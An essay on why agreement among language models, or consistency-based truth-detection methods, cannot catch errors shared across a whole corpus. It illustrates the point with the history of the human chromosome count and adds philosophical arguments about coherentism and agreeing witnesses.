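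Historians disagree about the timing. Kevles puts the work in the second half of 1955, starting with Tjio's visit in August. In *50 years after*, Arnason (2006) concluded from the laboratory's logbook that Levan probably made the first preliminary counts of 46 just before Christmas and Tjio the first conclusive preparations in early January. Tjio and Levan wanted someone to check the cells that give rise to sperm before they declared 46 the human number. Charles Ford and John Hamerton confirmed the count in testis tissue the same year.

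### Observations that people had set aside

Although the textbooks agreed on 48 chromosomes, evidence for 46 kept appearing, and the people who saw it usually doubted it. In Lund, Eva Hansen-Melander and two colleagues repeatedly counted 46 in the livers of embryos, but suspended their study because they could not find all 48. Tjio and Levan write that they learned of this after reaching their own conclusion, while Genetics Unzipped's *The case of the missing human chromosomes* presents it as the first hint.

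In 1955, Paul Polani, a London physician studying Turner's syndrome, suspected that a missing X chromosome caused it. He and a colleague managed to count 45 chromosomes in one cell, but they mistrusted the figure, partly because humans were thought to have 48 chromosomes, so a missing X should have left 47. The true total is 46, so a missing X leaves 45. The false total made a plausible observation look like a mistake, as when a repair program keeps a well-attested falsehood and discards a true claim that conflicts with it.

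The mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes also produced new findings that agreed with it. In 1952 Ursula Mittwoch counted 24 chromosomes in the sex cells of a male patient with Down's syndrome. Because 24 is half of 48, her result seemed to show that the syndrome had no chromosomal cause. Researchers in Paris later found that people with the syndrome have an extra chromosome. An advisor that read Mittwoch's result in 1953 would have seen what looked like another independent confirmation of 48.

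The count of 48 chromosomes was a nearly universal error, with two exceptions in print: Painter's 1921 remark about the clearest cells, and the photographs. Tjio and Levan thought that an excellent photograph of Hsu's, reproduced in a 1953 book, fitted 46 better than 48, as did many others already published. Tjio later went back to old textbooks and could count 46 in some of their pictures (Distillations, *Joe Hin Tjio Counts Chromosomes*, 2024).

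Those photographs matter to the two-worlds argument because the text of a book would have given 48 whichever number was true, while the images depended on the chromosomes actually in the cell. A model trained only on words would have had almost no evidence of the error, but one that could count chromosomes in an image might have found the conflict. This is easier to say in hindsight. Tjio already expected 46 when reopening the textbooks, and expectation had misled skilled observers before.

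### Why more advisors do not help

Forty confirmations did not make 48 true, because the people making them shared a method and an expectation. Panels of language models have the same weakness, and Liu gives a formula for it. The shared-error floor, the share of questions on which every model in a panel gives the same wrong answer, is

floor = sᴹ × the product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), where k = 1/ρ − 1.

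Here M is the number of models, a is their average accuracy, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, meaning how strongly one model's failure on a question is associated with another's. s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer.

In the formula, each question has its own difficulty, which is the same for all the models. The product is the chance that all M models are wrong, and multiplying it by sᴹ gives the chance that they are also wrong in the same way. For three models with a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, k is 1 and the product is 0.3/1 × 1.3/2 × 2.3/3 ≈ 0.15.

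| Models with 70% accuracy | Floor, three models | Floor, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors (ρ near 0), only one tempting wrong answer (s = 1) | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| Correlated errors (ρ = 0.5), s = 1 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Correlated errors (ρ = 0.5), s = 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.003 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Liu measured an average of 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 between different models of one family, and 0.68 between repeated answers from a single model. Adding two models removes most of the unanimous errors if the wrong answers scatter, as in the bottom row, but less than a third if they are all the same. In that case, even a hundred models would be unanimously wrong on about 1.3% of questions.

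The formula underestimates the risk from universal errors. It assumes that every model has some chance of answering each question correctly, so the floor always falls towards zero as the panel grows. But if every model has learned the same falsehood and none can derive the truth, that chance is zero. If 2% of the questions rest on such errors, the panel will be unanimous and wrong on at least 2% of questions, however many models it includes.

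Liu also measured the floor directly, with four models from four companies:

| Test | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3.0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 4.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, ten options) | 14.3% |

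The figure for MMLU-Pro is high partly because models choosing from a list give the same wrong answer more often than models writing their own answers. The formula predicted 41% for this test, assuming a single tempting wrong answer. Replacing sᴹ with the sum s₁ᴹ + s₂ᴹ + …, which allows for several such answers, lowered the prediction to 15.5%.

Agreement among models is much stronger evidence that an answer is right in some subjects than in others. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro.

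The 3% on GPQA comes from six questions out of 198, and Liu read all six. In two, the models were right, but the automatic grader rejected the form of their answer. One was a titration problem. Its answer key listed two pH values, and the models gave the same values in a sentence. In the other, the key was "1, 2, 4" and the models answered "1, 2, and 4". Leaving out these two questions lowers the floor to 2%.

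The four remaining cases reflect shared habits more than shared false beliefs. In one, all the models gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. In another, they left out the same details of a molecule's three-dimensional arrangement. The third question was about what an absorption line in light from a distant source reveals. All four models made the standard association with hydrogen's 21-centimetre line, but the key's answer was the cold atomic gas between the stars. In the fourth, they counted 2,500 revolutions of a particle in an accelerator, while the key had 3,536. These differ by a factor of √2, so the models probably all made the same assumption about the accelerating voltage.

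Each of these questions has an answer key, so the floor Liu measured consists of errors other people can correct, not universal errors.

For estimates, where errors can cancel out, the limit takes a different form. Fortuna and Bertalanič split the error of each answer in their study into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its typical error on this question + a random remainder

Averaging shrinks only the remainder, because the first two parts are the same in every answer that a model gives to the question. A team of N is worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between two of the team's answers. Answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty of them are worth 1.1 independent answers. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty are worth about 1.65.

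Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used a single model, but no mixture beat the best model in it. Debate left the shared error in place but cut disagreement within teams by 93%, so an observer might have mistaken the convergence for progress.

The members of these teams were independent in the usual statistical sense. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted each model's typical error on a question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between members. The teams failed because their members' answers all centered on the same wrong value.

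### Coherent beliefs and agreeing witnesses

Philosophers argued about this limit long before language models existed. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists two classic objections. The isolation objection is that fit among beliefs need not be evidence about the world outside them. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs there could be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. The two reservoirs are a small case of the second objection, except that the texts are identical and only the facts differ.

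In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the best-known argument for coherence. Suppose several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. They could have told so many different false stories that their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence unless the story were true.

A calculation shows when this works. Say that ten suspects are equally likely to have committed a crime, and that a witness names the right one 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If the witnesses all name John, the probability that John did it is:

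| Witnesses naming John | Independent, each right 30% of the time | Independent, each guessing blindly | All repeating the first, who is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 62% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 86% | 10% | 30% |

Lewis's argument is correct for the first kind of witness. The other two columns show that it works only if each witness has some credibility alone and the agreement does not come from copying.

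Laurence BonJour denied the first requirement in 1985, holding that enough agreement between independent witnesses would point to the truth even if none of them had any credibility to begin with. Michael Huemer and later Erik Olsson proved otherwise. Let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that A is true. If neither report alone changes the probability of A, then each is as likely when A is false as when it is true:

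P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁ | not A) and P(E₂ | A) = P(E₂ | not A).

If each witness's report is equally likely whether or not A is true, and the reports are independent given the truth about A, then the probability of both reports is the product of their individual probabilities. That product is also the same whether or not A is true, so hearing both reports doesn't change the probability of A.

Some philosophers dispute the premises. Huemer came to think that the proof defines independence and lack of credibility badly, and found other definitions under which individually worthless reports can sometimes provide evidence together. The original definitions remain standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ted Poston argues that the result depends on treating coherence as a matter of probability, and that a theory based on how well beliefs explain each other would avoid it. BonJour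 has gradually moved away from coherentism.

Even when the reports are credible and independent, the more coherent of two sets of reports is not always the more probable, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in a 2003 book, and Olsson, in a 2005 book, proved that this holds for every informative measure of coherence of the usual kind, calculated from the probabilities of the reported claims. Coherence can still raise the probability of a particular claim, as in the first column of the table.

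Texts that repeat a universal error are like the witnesses in the last column. The cytologists who confirmed Painter's count fall between the first and last columns. They examined fresh cells, so their counts depended partly on the true number, but also on the number they expected.

Most coherentists answer the two objections by giving a special role to beliefs that come fairly directly from experience. On this view, coherence can strengthen an existing justification but cannot create one. For an advisor, agreement among texts is therefore evidence only if some of them report observations that could have come out differently.

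### Methods that use consistency as a sign of truth

Several methods for finding errors in language models rely on consistency, and each meets this limit. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues introduced one of them in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The system asks a model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then measures how widely they are spread:

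entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the groups. If ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is 1.03, which suggests that the model is making things up. If all ten mean the same, the entropy is zero.

A model trained on the textbooks of 1950 would answer that humans have 48 chromosomes ten times out of ten, so the entropy of its answers would be zero. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use their method to detect arbitrary answers, and they explicitly exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception.

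Contrast-consistent search looks inside the model instead. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and one answering no. They recorded the model's internal activity for both and trained a simple classifier to assign each a probability of being true, without telling it any correct answers. Training minimised

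(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 100%, and the second penalises answering 50% to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the classifier was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers.

Many features other than truth also have the property that this formula rewards. Any feature that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, can get a perfect score. If p(yes) is 1 and p(no) is 0 for one group, and the reverse for the other, both terms are zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* and showed that the problem occurs in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each text, the method often learned to detect which word had been added.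 When the texts included the opinion of a character called Alice, it could learn to predict her opinion.

Agreement with the textbooks is another feature that passes, because textbooks support a statement or its denial but rarely both. It matches the truth on most questions, so even a classifier that scored very well could have learned it instead of truth. The two differ only on questions where the textbooks are wrong, which are the questions that matter to an advisor looking for universal errors. Swapping the labels on the two groups in Burns and colleagues' classifier also leaves the score of a consistent solution unchanged, so someone has to use outside information to determine which group is the true one.

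Newer methods search for a whole set of labels that fit together. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues had a model label many examples so that it could predict each label from all the others, with a penalty for logical contradictions. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones for checking school mathematics and for questions about common misconceptions. People wrote the misconception questions because published sources correct those misconceptions, and the model had read the corrections. The second result is therefore a case of minority-correct belief, not of an error that no source corrects. The method failed when the model did not already use the concept, doing no better than chance at finding an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun.

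In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on three harder kinds of question sets. In the first, some other feature stood out more than truth. In the second, one answer was much more common than the other. In the third, some questions had no answer the model could give. No method did reliably well on any of the three. The first is most like the case of a universal error, because a claim's general acceptance is likely to be much more prominent in the model than its truth.

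All these methods can reveal something the model has learned but does not output. They cannot reveal the truth when the corpus neither contains nor implies it. Training does not help either, since Krestnikov's models generally did not favour the truth over a consistent false rule.

### Following a false claim's consequences

One reply is that perfectly coherent errors must be rare, because the consequences of a false claim, followed far enough, should conflict with something that somebody has observed. On this view, an advisor that finds no conflict should search more widely before concluding that none exists.

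The history of the chromosome count gives this reply some support. The false number made a missing X look impossible in Polani's cell, stopped the liver study in Lund, and disagreed with published photographs. None of these conflicts was decisive, but weak evidence adds up. If each of twenty independent observations is only 1.2 times as likely with 46 chromosomes as with 48, together they favour 46 by 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1. A person is unlikely to collect twenty such observations from scattered papers, but an advisor that has read all the papers might.

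The first difficulty is that people often filter observations before they publish them. The Lund group set its counts aside, Polani distrusted the count of 45, and Hsu's difficulties became known only from later recollections. A corpus ending in 1955 would have contained the forty confirmations and very little of the contrary evidence, so it would have looked more consistent than what the laboratories had observed.

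The second is that the reply is strong for general laws but weak for isolated facts, because claims differ in how much follows from them. The law of gravity has consequences for every planet, moon and tide, so a false version would conflict with thousands of measurements. The depth of one reservoir affects its capacity and little else. The same is true of many facts an advisor might be asked about, such as the year of a minor treaty or the dose used in one old trial.

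The two-worlds argument is consistent with this reply, because it applies only when both worlds would have produced the same texts. A single published observation that fits one world better gives at least a slight reason to favor that world. But when an advisor finds no conflict, it usually cannot tell whether the claim is true, whether it has not searched far enough, or whether the claim is an error that agrees with everything else.

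### What breaks the tie

When nothing in the corpus distinguishes the two possibilities, the advisor needs information that would differ between them. For the reservoir, someone could measure the depth again with a weighted line and find that it is 12 metres instead of 15.

Existing data can also be used to test a claim if people gathered them without relying on it. Suppose the reservoir has vertical walls and a surface of 2 square kilometres. At the published depth of 15 metres it would hold 30 million cubic metres, and at 12 metres it would hold 24 million. If the operators' logs show that the full reservoir once ran dry after releasing 24 million cubic metres while nothing was flowing in, the published depth is wrong. The logs may have been in an office for decades without entering any model's training data.

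More data of the same kind may not expose an error. The 261 cells with 46 chromosomes show that the new method gave repeatable results, but forty earlier studies had repeatedly found 48. Tjio and Levan's count was more believable because their techniques removed known causes of miscounting. No blade cut the chromosomes, the chromosomes lay spread out in one plane, and Tjio and Levan often watched through the microscope while they squashed a single cell, to make sure that no chromosomes escaped. Ford and Hamerton then confirmed the count in a different tissue, which made it less likely that 46 was peculiar to embryonic lungs.

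An advisor with access to instruments, laboratory records or original images can look for such evidence itself. One that has only texts can still work out which observation would differ if the claim were wrong, and ask somebody to make it. Painter had already narrowed the human chromosome count to 46 or 48 in 1921, and had offered samples to anyone who would recount them.
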